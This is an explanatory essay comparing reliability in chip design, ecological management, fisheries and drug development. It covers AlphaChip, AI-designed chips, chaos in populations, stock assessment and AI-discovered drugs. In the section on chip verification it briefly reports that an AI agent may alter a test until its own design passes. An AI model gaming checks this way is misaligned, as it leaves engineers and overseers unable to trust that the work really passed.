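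Teams make the problem manageable by checking blocks separately. But Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* warns that a product can still fail even when every block is correct and the software starts up on a simulated chip. Such failures come from combinations, such as firmware with power-saving features, whose parts different teams checked separately or that nobody had written down. Ten blocks have 45 possible pairs and 100 blocks have 4,950, so the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of blocks. This resembles the design-complexity model, in which progress slows as more parts interact.

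Engineers also have to repeat checks after each change, and the size of an edit doesn't reliably predict how many they must repeat. Wang points out that changing one line can alter the layout and timing of much of a chip if the line controls a signal that goes to many places. A large rewrite of some arithmetic, however, may leave the chip's behaviour unchanged.

Understaffing has probably made things worse. Matt Graham of Cadence, which also sells design software, told Semiconductor Engineering that some companies had gone from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year, and that nobody was hiring enough people to match. Part of the fall in first-time success may therefore come from too little checking rather than ineffective checks.

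### Where physical trial still matters

Restoration doesn't work for analogue circuits, which handle continuously varying signals such as those from a microphone or an antenna, because the exact voltage is the information and rounding it to 0 or 1 would destroy it. Analogue designers have good simulators, but noise, heat and stray effects between neighbouring wires all change the result. Two transistors drawn identically also come out slightly different. The random part of this difference is inversely proportional to the square root of their area, so halving it takes transistors with four times the area. Much of the skill is knowing which parts have to match and how to arrange them, and programs have automated far less of this than of digital design. Engineers therefore usually convert analogue signals to digital ones as early as they can.

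Engineers who develop a factory's manufacturing process depend even more on trial and error. A chip goes through hundreds of steps in which machines deposit, pattern and remove thin layers of material, and the result of each step depends on the earlier ones. Nobody can fully simulate, for example, how an electrically charged gas will etch billions of tiny trenches evenly across a wafer. So engineers process test wafers, measure them and adjust the gas flow, pressure and temperature, guided partly by experience. A complete run through the factory can take months.

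Digital designers can skip most physical trials because process engineers have already done them and recorded the results as design rules and cell data. When a factory introduces a new process, engineers have to repeat the trials.

### The dispute over Google's layout method

Chip layout shows what can go wrong when a quick test poorly predicts the final result. In one important step, macro placement, designers position large blocks such as memory arrays. The positions affect the length of the wires, which in turn affects the chip's speed and power use. Researchers have worked on the problem for more than half a century because nobody has a fast way to find the best arrangement for a large chip.

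In 2021 researchers at Google reported in *Nature* that a program could produce layouts in under six hours that were as good as those of human experts or better. The program, later named AlphaChip, uses reinforcement learning, which means that it learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. It places the macros one at a time on a grid. Another program then positions the standard cells in clusters, and AlphaChip is rewarded for a low cost:

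cost = W + 0.5 × D + 0.5 × C

Here *W* measures wire length, *D* measures how tightly the parts are packed and *C* measures how congested the wiring is. A layout with *W* = 0.092, *D* = 0.509 and *C* = 0.829 has a cost of 0.761. The cost is a quick substitute for the chip's real speed, power use and area, which engineers can estimate well only after commercial software has completed the layout.

Critics, including another team at Google, argued that older methods did at least as well. One of these, simulated annealing, makes random changes to a layout and keeps those that improve it, but sometimes accepts a worse layout to avoid getting stuck. An early replication by Cheng and colleagues supported the critics.

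In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) defended the original method. They objected that the replication had skipped pre-training, the method's main advantage, in which AlphaChip practises on other chips. They also said it had used 26 processes to collect experience instead of 512, stopped training too soon, and tested on older manufacturing processes of 45 and 12 nanometres. Below about 10 nanometres, factories often print a layer in several passes, which makes wiring congested at lower densities. Google had meanwhile sent AlphaChip layouts for 10, 15 and 25 blocks to manufacture in three successive generations of its AI chips. *Nature* investigated the complaints and upheld the original paper in 2024.

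Cheng and colleagues repeated the work to meet these objections. They used Google's pre-trained model, 256 data-collecting processes, twice the recommended number of training rounds, and some 7-nanometre designs. Across nine combinations of chip and manufacturing process, simulated annealing reached a lower cost-function value than AlphaChip in six and produced shorter wires in seven, though AlphaChip had better timing in most. A commercial program from Cadence produced the shortest wires in all but one case. For the larger chips, human experts beat AlphaChip in five of six cases. On one processor, AlphaChip needed about 21,500 processor-hours, simulated annealing about 900, and the Cadence program fewer than three.

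They also tested the cost formula by completing 30 high-scoring AlphaChip layouts with commercial software and comparing the formula's rankings with the final results. The formula picked the layout with shorter final wiring about 70% of the time, but for timing it was close to chance. Goldie and colleagues had called an earlier version of this test flawed. All 30 layouts scored well, and a narrow range of scores lowers any correlation. But a program improving an already good layout works in this range. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) describes a possible remedy, learning the reward from experts' layouts, since experts weigh factors that a simple formula leaves out.

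The manufactured chips show that AlphaChip's layouts are good enough to use, but not that another method would have done worse on the same chips. Goldie and colleagues report a blind internal study from 2020 in which AlphaChip beat one commercial program by 13 to 4 and another by 15 to 1, leaving out ties, but the vendors' licences forbid public comparisons. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since Goldie and colleagues developed AlphaChip and Igor Markov, a leading critic, works for Synopsys. The public evidence favours the critics. Testing a layout takes days, but the argument has gone on for years, mainly because Google has not released all the data and code that outsiders would need.

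### Chips designed by AI agents

AI agents now attempt far more than layout. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) gave an agent a 219-word description of a processor. In 12 hours, the agent produced several versions of a complete layout, with a calculated clock speed of 1.48 gigahertz and a benchmark score similar to that of an Intel Celeron from 2011. It produced a file ready for a factory, but the paper reports no manufactured chip.

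In August 2026 the startup Architect Labs announced Redwood, a chip for running AI models. Two people wrote the specification, and the company's AI system designed and checked the chip in under two weeks. Redwood runs real language models on an FPGA. The company says it delivers 3.4 times as much performance per watt as the Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer. According to 华尔街见闻's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款！*, this figure is an estimate, based on the FPGA measurements, of how the design would perform if Samsung manufactured it. Peddie (2026) called the project "a prototype and a projection" in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*.

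Downing (2026) reported in November, in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, that another AI-designed processor, Frostbite, achieved 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple conventional core in tests before manufacture. Without AI tuning of the workloads, the advantage fell to 3.83 times.

The Taiwanese company TSMC has manufactured Jalapeño, an AI chip that OpenAI designed with Broadcom (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI says that the project took nine months from initial design to tape-out, when designers send the finished layout to the factory, and that its AI models sped up parts of the work. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), of the newsletter SemiAnalysis, count about 16 months from the first hiring. They tested the chip at OpenAI's invitation and judged it industry-leading, which is unusual for a company's first chip. But Tom's Hardware found it unclear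 how extensively the companies had used AI. Jalapeño therefore has the best measured result of these projects, but AI's share of the work is harder to judge than in the others. The designs that AI produced almost alone had yet to be tested as manufactured chips.

AI is already common in verification. In the 2026 survey, 82.8% of participants used it beyond trial projects, but only 9.0% had integrated it broadly, according to Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification*. The survey counted older machine-learning methods as AI. The main barriers were fitting it into existing software, poor data and lack of trust, rather than cost.

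Wang argues that faster design does not by itself produce finished chips faster. Synopsys has reported speeding up one part of the work by as much as 50 times. But if checking takes half of a project's time and AI makes everything else 50 times faster, the project still takes 51% as long as before. Agents can help with checking too, but one that misreads a requirement may write both a faulty design and a test that the design passes. An agent may also change a test until its design passes. Wang recommends letting agents propose changes while people keep control of the requirements and the final checks.

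Manufacturing a chip takes months, however quickly it is designed, and each respin adds more. AI may therefore save the most time by finding errors before the first chip is made. By the rough calculation above, catching half of the serious errors now missed would raise the first-time success rate from 5% to 22%, and catching 90% would raise it to 74%.

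## Why is ecological management still hard to make reliable?

People who manage lakes, forests and farmland have to work with whatever species live there, most of which nobody has studied in any detail, whereas a chip designer builds with standard cells that a supplier has already measured. For ecological management to become routine, an engineer would have to be able to forecast next year's insect numbers within a stated margin, restore a drained wetland to a specified condition, or release a predator against a pest with a known, high chance of success.

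Biological control of pests has unusually good records. In classical biological control, people import a natural enemy from the pest's native region, hoping it will settle permanently. *Trends in the Classical Biological Control of Insect Pests by Insects* (Cock, Murphy and colleagues, 2016) counted 6,158 such introductions by the end of 2010. The imported insect established itself in about a third of them, and only 620, or 10% of the total, brought the pest under satisfactory control. Those successes involved just 172 pests, an average of 3.6 per pest, because people repeated what had worked. For example, the vedalia beetle from Australia rescued California's citrus groves from a scale insect in the late 1880s, and growers in dozens of other countries later used it in the same way. A beetle like this is close to a standardized core, but finding one still takes trial releases, because researchers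 can test in quarantine what an insect will eat but not whether it will survive and spread outdoors.

Restoration has less clear results. *Structural and Functional Loss in Restored Wetland Ecosystems* (Moreno-Mateos et al., 2012) compared 621 restored or newly created wetlands with natural ones. Even a century after restoration, measures of plant and animal life in these wetlands averaged 26% lower than in the natural ones, and measures of functions such as carbon storage averaged 23% lower. These averages don't show what share of projects succeeded, and no single figure could, because projects define success differently.

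### Chaos in wild populations

Chaos has been a suspected cause of this difficulty since the 1970s, when the ecologist Robert May showed that very simple population models can behave chaotically. Field data seemed to rule it out. One global survey found chaos in only 1 of 634 population records.

Researchers returned to the question in 2022 with 172 field records, each containing 30 to 197 observations. They first tried six methods of detecting chaos on simulated populations whose true behaviour they knew, and dropped three that were wrong too often. The best of the others estimates whether similar states of a population tend to move apart or together over time. In the simulations, it missed 29% of the chaotic populations and wrongly flagged 4% of the rest. It classified 34% of the field records as chaotic. If its error rates were the same in the field, the true share *p* satisfies

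0.34 = 0.71p + 0.04(1 − p)

which gives a *p* of about 45%.

Earlier surveys had mostly used models in which a population's next size depends only on its present size. Such models treat the effects of other species as random noise, but a hare population of a given size may grow or shrink depending on how many lynx there are. When the researchers restricted their own method in the same way, the share of records classified as chaotic fell from 34% to 10%. They also counted by location, because records from the same place may reflect the same underlying dynamics. On a conservative test, 12 of 57 locations were chaotic.

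Chaos therefore seems to be common in nature, but not concentrated where management is hardest. The method found it in about 80% of plankton records, 43% of insect records, 29% of fish records and only 16–18% of bird and mammal records. Records of long-lived animals cover fewer generations, which may hide some chaos, but forecast errors also grow more slowly for large animals. Among chaotic populations, the rate of error growth was roughly proportional to body mass to the power of −1/6, so populations of an animal a million times heavier can be predicted about ten times as far ahead. Chaotic populations were even slightly easier to forecast one time step ahead than the others.

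The most detailed evidence of ecological chaos comes from a plastic tank in a German laboratory. *Chaos in a long-term experiment with a plankton community* (Benincà, Huisman and colleagues, 2008) analyses the results. Researchers filled the tank with 90 litres of water from the Baltic Sea, including its bacteria, algae and small animals, and counted the organisms twice a week for 2,319 days. Although light, temperature and salinity stayed constant, the numbers kept rising and falling by factors of hundreds or thousands.

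Benincà and colleagues trained a neural network on the counts. Forecasts a few days ahead explained 70–90% of the variation in most species, but forecasts 15–30 days ahead were much less accurate. Either chaos or random disturbances could cause this decline, so the team compared the network with the best linear model, which cannot produce chaos. The network predicted significantly better. The team also measured how fast similar states of the tank moved apart. The rate averaged 0.057 per day and was nearly the same for all nine variables they could test, which suggests the whole food web shared the same chaotic behaviour. A second method, less sensitive to noise, gave 0.04 per day.

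An error growing at 0.057 per day doubles in about 12 days. By the simple formula used for weather forecasts, counting the plankton ten times as accurately would extend the forecast by about 40 days, so both measurement error and chaos limited the forecast for the tank. Benincà and colleagues suggest that other food webs may also become unpredictable after 5 to 15 generations. For a mammal with a four-year generation, that would be 20 to 60 years, longer than most management plans.

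Telesh, Schubert and colleagues (2019), in *Chaos theory discloses triggers and drivers of plankton dynamics in stable environment*, found signs of chaos in a year-long experiment with several tanks, which makes the result less likely to be a fluke of one tank. Even systems with only two species can be hard to predict. *Differences in initial abundances reveal divergent dynamic structures in Gause's predator–prey experiments* re-examined classic laboratory cultures of one predator and one prey, and found that copies of the same culture often diverged quickly from similar starting numbers. A model fitted to one copy predicted another poorly. Chaos, chance and other nonlinear effects all contributed, so even in the laboratory, not every failed forecast can be attributed to chaos.

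### Moving a model to a new place

An ecologist may use a model of where a plant grows in the Alps to predict where it will grow in Norway. The model may have linked the plant's range to temperature when the range actually depended on a grazing animal that happened to avoid cold slopes. Mullainathan and Rambachan described this problem of unmeasured features for patchwork sciences.

In *Outstanding Challenges in the Transferability of Ecological Models* (2018), Yates, Bouchet and colleagues list what can make a model predict poorly in a new place: the traits of the species, biased sampling, interactions with other species, relationships that change over time, and how different the new place is from the old one. They could not say how often transfers succeed, because ecologists had no widely applicable way to score them. They considered the lack of such a score the most immediate obstacle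 to understanding the problem. Protein researchers, by contrast, had used a common score for decades before they had a reliable method. Yates and colleagues recommended basing models on well-established mechanisms to make them transfer better. For example, a measured limit on how much cold a plant can survive should hold in both the Alps and Norway.

More recent forecasts of West Nile virus, which mosquitoes spread from birds to people, show that results can vary widely within one country. *A Regionally Determined Climate‐Informed West Nile Virus Forecast Technique* compared climate-based forecasts against a baseline built from past case numbers. Using two climate variables improved the score by 53% in the Northern Plains of the United States but by only 7% in the Desert Southwest, where the uncertainty range included no improvement. The national average of 22% would be a poor guide for a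 health department in either region.

### The same data, different answers

Ecologists can also disagree about a single place. In *Same data, different analysts*, Gould, Fraser and colleagues (2025) gave 174 teams two unpublished datasets and a question about each. The first question was whether blue tit chicks grow less when they have more siblings, and the second was how grass cover affects the number of eucalyptus seedlings. The teams worked separately and chose their own statistical methods.

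On average, the blue tit analyses found clearly slower growth in larger broods, but individual estimates ranged from a large reduction to almost nothing, and a few found a statistically significant effect in the opposite direction. The eucalyptus analyses had an average close to zero. About a third of them found a significant effect, some positive and some negative. The Conversation's *Two questions, hundreds of scientists, no easy answers* counted the written conclusions:

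| Conclusion | Siblings and chick growth | Grass and seedlings |
|---|---|---|
| Negative effect | 64 | 18 |
| No effect | 5 | 31 |
| Positive effect | 0 | 6 |
| Mixed effect | 5 | 8 |
| All answers | 74 | 63 |

Only 37 of the 64 teams that found slower growth in larger broods thought the evidence was conclusive.

Some of this disagreement arose because the questions were ambiguous. "Growth" could mean a chick's weight or the length of its leg, and teams that chose differently were answering slightly different questions. A manager faces the same ambiguity, though, because nobody tells her which version matters for the forest she is replanting. Every team here had the same birds and the same plots, so differences between places could not have caused any of the spread. This complicates the case for context-dependence, because when two ecologists report different effects from two forests, the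 cause may be either the forests or the ecologists' own choices.

### Forecasting seven lakes

Ecologists have recently begun to publish forecasts in advance and score all of them, copying a practice that served weather forecasters well. The National Ecological Observatory Network (NEON) runs standardized monitoring sites across the United States, and the NEON Forecasting Challenge invites anyone to predict its measurements. *What can we learn from 100,000 freshwater forecasts?* (Olsson, Carey and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the forecasts for seven lakes in 2023. Participants predicted surface water temperature and dissolved oxygen for each of the next 30 days, and had to state how uncertain they were.

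The main baseline was the average for that day of the year in earlier years. Only 10 of 29 other temperature models and 6 of 15 oxygen models beat it over the whole 30 days, and the gains were small. The best temperature model, which calculates how heat moves through a lake, beat the baseline's average score by 0.22°C. (For a forecast that gives a single number, the score is the size of the error.) The successful oxygen models beat the baseline by between 0.01 and 0.08 milligrams per litre.

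Most of the successful temperature models lost their advantage between 15 and 25 days ahead. Olsson and colleagues think weather is one reason, because the lake models used weather forecasts that were poor beyond about ten days. Chaos in the atmosphere may therefore limit a lake forecast even if nothing in the lake is chaotic.

The machine-learning models did well but were not always the most accurate. All three beat the baseline for both temperature and oxygen, while only four of the eight physics-based temperature models beat theirs. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees that each correct errors left by earlier ones, was the only model to beat the temperature baseline on all 30 days. Its 80% ranges contained 80.4% of the measurements, very close to the intended share. But the best physics-based model was more accurate for the first 16 days, and the other two machine-learning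 models did worse than repeating the last measurement for the first three. Machine-learning models took the top three places for oxygen, but nobody had entered a physics-based model there.

The results also varied from lake to lake. At two lakes in North Dakota, the best ten models on average kept their advantage over past averages for all 30 days, while at four other lakes they lost it within 12 days. The North Dakota lakes were unusually warm that year, so past averages predicted their conditions poorly and almost any sensible model could do better. The longer advantage may not mean that the models represented those lakes more accurately.

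A lake's temperature depends mostly on physics, and its oxygen level depends only partly on living things. The challenge also accepted forecasts of chlorophyll, the most biological of the three variables and an indicator of how much algae a lake contains, but Olsson and colleagues had to leave these forecasts out because of problems with the data. Participants also had short records to learn from, between 167 and 2,154 days depending on the lake and variable, while AI weather models learn from about 40 years of global data. These results are therefore a weak test of what AI could do with better data.

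### Does ecology have general laws?

The British ecologist John Lawton blamed part of the difficulty on which systems ecologists chose to study. In *Are There General Laws in Ecology?* (1999), he argued that ecological rules exist but nearly always depend on circumstances. With one or two species, ecologists can work out which circumstances matter. Over whole continents, local details tend to average out and simple patterns appear, such as larger areas tending to contain more species. Communities of many species living in one place fall between these two cases, and Lawton called the study of them "a mess". He wanted ecologists to spend less effort on them and more on large-scale patterns.

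The American ecologist Daniel Simberloff replied in *Community Ecology: Is It Time to Move On?* (2004). He agreed that the field has few general laws but denied that this makes it weak. Local experiments reveal how particular communities work, he argued, and many environmental problems require that knowledge. Someone restoring a marsh can't use a pattern that holds only at the scale of continents. His argument is a good defence of local research, but it also implies that each new site may need its own research, which is far from routine engineering.

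Some generalizations do hold across many sites. One is that a foreign species is more likely to invade if more individuals arrive. *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions* combined 56 studies and found an average correlation equivalent to about 0.44, which when squared means that the number of arrivals accounts for roughly 19% of the variation in outcomes. The strength of the effect differed substantially between studies, and the average may be too high, since analyses that included other causes found smaller effects. A port authority could use the rule to decide which ships to inspect first, but not to predict whether one shipload will start an invasion.

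### Why fisheries do better

Fisheries managers mostly deal with one species at a time, the case in which Lawton expected the circumstances to be manageable. They work with stocks, which are populations of a species treated as a unit. In a stock assessment, scientists combine catch records, surveys and other data to estimate how many fish there are and what share people remove each year. Managers then set a catch limit.

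A simple model explains the usual target. Suppose that a stock of *B* tonnes grows each year by

growth = r × B × (1 − B/K)

where *K* is the size of the stock without fishing and *r* is its growth rate when it is small. A tiny stock adds little because it has few parents, and a full one adds little because food is short. Growth is greatest at half of *K*, where it equals rK/4. This is the maximum sustainable yield. If *K* is 100,000 tonnes and *r* is 0.4, managers should keep the stock at 50,000 tonnes and let boats take 20% of it, or 10,000 tonnes, each year.

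Now suppose that scientists overestimate the stock by 20%. If managers respond with a permanent limit of 12,000 tonnes, boats will remove more than the stock can ever replace, and it will collapse. But if scientists reassess the stock every year and managers allow 20% of each new estimate, boats really take 24%. The stock then settles at

100,000 × (1 − 0.24/0.4) = 40,000 tonnes

This is below the target but stable, even though scientists repeat the same mistake every year. The yearly reassessment works as feedback, like a thermostat.

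Managers can also test rules in simulation before using them. In *An Evaluation of Rebuilding Policies for U.S. Fisheries*, Benson, Cooper and Carruthers (2016) simulated the existing American method of rebuilding depleted stocks and three alternatives, using six types of fish life history and five possible fishery scenarios. Such a simulation can show that a rule fails when estimates are wrong, without risking any fish, but it covers only the dangers its designers included.

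*Effective fisheries management instrumental in improving fish stock status* (Hilborn, Amoroso et al., 2020) found that scientifically assessed stocks, which supply about half of the world's marine catch, were growing on average and had reached their targets. In regions with less-developed management, boats caught about three times the share of the fish, and stocks were half as abundant. Sustainable Fisheries UW, a website that carries Hilborn's newsletter, reports in *Fish populations around the world are improving* (2020) that the analysis covered 882 stocks, up from 166 in a similar 2009 analysis. Of the fisheries considered overfished in 2009, 78% had improved.

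Boris Worm, who led the 2009 analysis, was less convinced that stocks were recovering. In *Recovery of assessed global fish stocks remains uncertain*, Britten, Duarte and Worm (2021) calculated the global average in ten reasonable ways, for example by counting every stock equally or giving more weight to large ones. Six of the ten showed a recovery. Up to 48% of individual stocks were below their target size, and up to 40% were being fished too heavily.

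The first figure is weaker evidence of poor management than it seems. If managers aimed exactly at the target and stocks varied around it, about half would be below it at any time even with good management. The second figure is stronger evidence because people control fishing directly. Fisheries management is therefore more dependable than most ecological management, but it still fails far too often to be routine engineering.

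*Drivers and rates of stock assessments in the United States* cites global studies in which fisheries management works best where scientists measure abundance and fishing most completely. But countries that can afford assessments can usually afford patrols and inspectors too, so this comparison can't show how much of the success comes from measurement. The order of events is better evidence. Fisheries scientists have measured the effects of fishing for over a century, but American stocks improved after Congress required catch limits and rebuilding plans in 1996. According to Sustainable Fisheries UW, European stocks also improved after reforms in 2002, as did Japanese stocks that received assessment-based catch limits from 1997. In these places, new rules came shortly before the recovery, while much of the science was already available.

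Weak enforcement has undermined fishery management in the Mediterranean. Scientists had surveyed and assessed many stocks there, and the European Union had passed rules against overfishing, but *The Mediterranean and Black Sea Fisheries at Risk from Overexploitation* reports that people who could profit from ignoring the rules often ignored them. *Management Effectiveness of the World's Marine Fisheries* (Mora, Myers and colleagues, 2009) likewise concluded that turning scientific advice into policy through an open process was central to keeping fisheries sustainable. Canada's problem with northern cod was measurement. The government set catch limits during the 1980s, but scientists had overestimated the stock, and it collapsed by 1992.

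Institutions therefore probably explain most of the timing of the recovery, while measurement allowed the rules to work. Neither would have been enough if fishing had not been a powerful cause of the decline. Within a year, a manager can reduce the number of fish that people kill, which directly affects the quantity that scientists measure. Someone restoring a wetland has to influence water, soil, plants and animals together, usually has no yearly estimate of how they are doing, and may wait decades to learn whether an early decision was wrong.

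## Why do treatments and clinical predictions so often fail in new patients?

Drug developers often wait years to find out that an early decision was wrong. Nearly every drug that enters human trials has looked promising in cells or animals, yet more than nine in ten never reach the market. Computer models that predict how patients will fare also often work well on patients from the trial or hospital that supplied their data but badly on anyone else.

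### From the laboratory to approval

A drug project usually starts with a target, such as a protein that seems to contribute to a disease. Chemists screen thousands or millions of compounds against it with the same quick test, then improve the most promising ones. After tests in cells and animals, the drug goes into human trials. Phase I checks safety and dose in 20 to 100 people, Phase II looks for signs that the drug works in up to several hundred patients, and Phase III compares it with the alternative in 300 to 3,000 (US Food and Drug Administration figures, as given in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, 2026). The company then asks the FDA or another regulator for approval.

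Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024) gives success rates for 10,954 development programmes, each for one drug and one disease, between 2014 and 2023. The last column shows what would happen to 1,000 programmes.

| Stage | Success rate | Programmes left from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 47.3% | 473 |
| Phase II | 28.0% | 132 |
| Phase III | 55.0% | 73 |
| Regulator's review | 91.8% | 67 |

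The overall rate is the product of the four:

0.473 × 0.280 × 0.550 × 0.918 ≈ 0.067, or 6.7%

Three years earlier it was 7.9%, according to In Vivo. More programmes end in Phase I than in Phase II, but Phase II has the lowest success rate and is usually the first real test of whether a drug helps patients. *Phase II and Phase III attrition rates 2011–2012* (Arrowsmith and Miller, 2013) covers 105 failures in the later phases for which companies had given a reason. The drug did not work well enough in 56% of them and was not safe enough in 28%.

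Companies also drop drugs for commercial reasons. Xtalks' *Clinical Trial Failures of 2026* cites an analysis which found that companies ended roughly twice as many Phase II and III trials early in 2023 as in 2013, and that business decisions were behind more of these terminations. Some of the recent fall in success rates may therefore have little to do with the drugs.

### The long fall in drugs per dollar

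Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs the FDA approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending halved about every nine years. Over those sixty years, research spending per approved drug therefore rose about 100-fold (2^(60/9) ≈ 100). The industry analyst Jack Scannell and colleagues named this trend Eroom's law, after Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards.

The tools of drug research improved greatly over the same period. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) notes that the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s. DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster. Determining a protein's structure by X-ray took less than a thousandth of the labour it had taken fifty years before. If the number of candidates or the speed of analysis had been the main constraint,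 drugs should have become much cheaper to find.

A common explanation is that earlier researchers already found the drugs that were easy to discover. Scannell and Bosley object that this is often circular, because people judge how hard a drug is to discover by how much it costs to discover. They accept that old drugs make new ones harder to sell. A new stomach-acid drug, for example, has to compete with cheap ones that already work. But this doesn't make a good molecule harder to discover.

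They suggest instead that the industry used up its best tests. A laboratory test that predicts well what will happen in patients leads to good drugs, and the disease then needs less research. Tests that predict poorly produce no cure, so researchers keep using them because they have nothing better. The average quality of the tests in use then falls, even as each test becomes faster and cheaper.

### How much a better test is worth

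Scannell and Bosley built a mathematical model to check whether this effect could be large enough. In the model, each candidate has a score on a laboratory test and a true value in patients. Both are normally distributed and measured in standard deviations from the average candidate. The correlation between them, ρ (rho), is the test's predictive validity. A test with a ρ of 1 ranks candidates exactly as results in patients would, and one with a ρ of 0 ranks them no better than chance.

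Among candidates with a test score of *y*, the average true value is ρy. Their true values spread around this average with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²). If a candidate needs a true value of at least *r* to become a drug, its chance of success is

P = 1 − Φ((r − ρy) / √(1 − ρ²))

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given point.

Suppose that 1 in 100 candidates would make a good drug, which puts *r* at 2.33. A company screens a million compounds and picks one with a one-in-a-million score, which is 4.75. If ρ is 0.4, compounds with that score have an average true value of 0.4 × 4.75 = 1.90, and the chance that the chosen compound would make a good drug is 32%. The company could then screen more compounds or use a slightly better test.

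| Compounds screened | Score of the pick | Correlation | Chance that it is a good drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.75 | 0.4 | 32% |
| 10 million | 5.20 | 0.4 | 39% |
| 100 million | 5.61 | 0.4 | 46% |
| 1 million | 4.75 | 0.5 | 52% |

Raising the test's correlation with true value by 0.1 helps more here than screening a hundred times as many compounds. Extreme scores are so rare that screening ten times as many compounds raises the best score by only 0.45. At a correlation of 0.4, that adds only 0.18 in true value, while raising the correlation by 0.1 adds 0.48. The better test has less of an advantage in smaller searches. With 1,000 compounds, either screening ten times as many or raising the correlation by 0.1 increases the chance from 12% to about 18%.

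Scannell and Bosley found the same pattern over much of the range they examined, and usually with other distributions too. Several mediocre tests are a poor substitute for one good one. If a tenth of the candidates are good and each test passes the top tenth, a single test with a correlation of 0.9 finds one good drug for every 14 candidates screened. Three tests in a row with correlations of 0.6 find only one for every 70, because they reject many good candidates. More of the candidates they pick are also wrong.

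### Good and bad tests in the history of medicine

The model shows that falling predictive validity could explain Eroom's law, but showing that it did requires historical evidence. Scannell, Bosley and colleagues compare two periods of antibacterial drug research in *Predictive validity in drug discovery*. Around 1930, researchers tested a few hundred compounds in infected animals. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, companies tested about 10 million compounds against isolated bacterial proteins and found fewer useful drugs. A compound that blocks a protein in a dish may never get inside a living bacterium, but when a treated mouse recovers, the drug has reached the infection and worked.

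Cancer research fits the same explanation. For decades, researchers tested cell-killing drugs in short experiments on cancer cells that grew fast in the laboratory. Some blood cancers double in size every one to four days, but some colon cancers take ten weeks or more. The drugs cured childhood leukaemias, Hodgkin's lymphoma and testicular cancer, but did much less for most patients with advanced cancer. Nelson had used almost the same contrast to argue that money could not explain uneven progress. Scannell and colleagues attribute this difference to the laboratory cells, which resembled only the cancers that the drugs went on to cure.

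Hepatitis C is stronger evidence for the fourth explanation because the good test came before the reliable drugs, as that explanation requires. The virus did not grow reliably in the laboratory, so companies had no practical way to look for drugs that attacked it directly. Then researchers invented the replicon, a piece of the virus's genetic material that copies itself inside cultured cells. Companies used it to test and improve compounds, and the resulting drugs transformed treatment.

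Nobody can calculate how well most laboratory test results correlate with results in people, because companies give people only the candidates that passed and never learn how the rejected ones would have done. Scannell and colleagues compare this correlation, called predictive validity, to dark matter, because it explains a good deal but is very hard to observe. Blaming a failed project's tests in hindsight is easy and could be circular. However, projects whose targets have support from human genetics have been about twice as likely to succeed as those without it. Researchers found this by looking back at past projects, so it doesn't show how well the genetic evidence would have predicted their results beforehand. Better matching of drugs to genetically defined diseases may also explain why approvals have risen since about 2012.

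### Drugs from AI

Companies have used AI mainly to find targets and design molecules. *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, by Haque and Sai-Palm, counts 117 drugs from 63 companies that had entered human trials with some help from AI. Of these, 60 had completed Phase I and 8 had completed Phase II, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026). A drug can complete a phase without succeeding in it. Other trackers count more than 170 drugs, because people disagree about how much AI a project must use to qualify. None had full FDA approval by November 2026.

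The best-known of them is rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Insilico used AI to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and to help design the molecule. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 71 patients received one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could breathe out after a full breath rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres on the placebo.

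Each group had only about 18 people, so the averages are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval was 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres for the highest dose and −116.1 to 75.6 for the placebo. A rough calculation from these intervals gives a difference of 119 millilitres between the groups, with an interval from about −10 to 250, which just includes zero. The pharmacologist Simon Cruwys pointed out in Drug Discovery News' *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment* that Insilico had tested the drug in the same laboratory models as everyone else, and that most drugs that passed those tests had failed in later trials. In July 2026, Insilico registered a Phase III trial that will treat about 320 patients for 52 weeks, long enough to show whether the improvement lasts.

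The drug closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, and the FDA should decide on it in early 2027. It succeeded in two Phase III trials, where 71.4% and 69.2% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11–13% on a placebo and about 30% on an older drug, according to Pharmacally's *Takeda’s Oral TYK2 Inhibitor Zasocitinib Delivers Strong Phase 3 Results*. Nimbus discovered it by combining machine learning with physics simulations, so calling it an AI drug is debatable. It acts on TYK2, a protein that an approved psoriasis drug already blocks, so Nimbus had good reason to expect that a better molecule would help patients.

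Companies with less proven targets have often had worse results. BenevolentAI's eczema cream was safe in a Phase II trial but did not reduce itching or inflammation. Verge Genomics used AI to choose its target for the nerve disease ALS, but the drug missed its main goal in an early trial, and the blood marker it should have lowered went up. Recursion dropped its lead drug, for abnormal blood vessels in the brain, after an encouraging early result did not hold up. According to an article in ProMarket, a drug can fail because the molecule is wrong or because the "biological bet" behind it is wrong, and AI has helped mostly with the molecule.

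### Faster discovery and better drugs

AI has made the early stages of drug development faster. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that Insilico went from finding the target to choosing a drug candidate in about 18 months. The company says in *AI Meets IPF* that it now takes an average of 13 months from the start of a project to reach a candidate, compared with 2.5 to 4 years for the industry. But finding a candidate two years sooner does not make it more likely to work. If the chance of approval is still 6.7%, there will be as many failures for each approved drug as before, and failures account for most of the cost of developing drugs.

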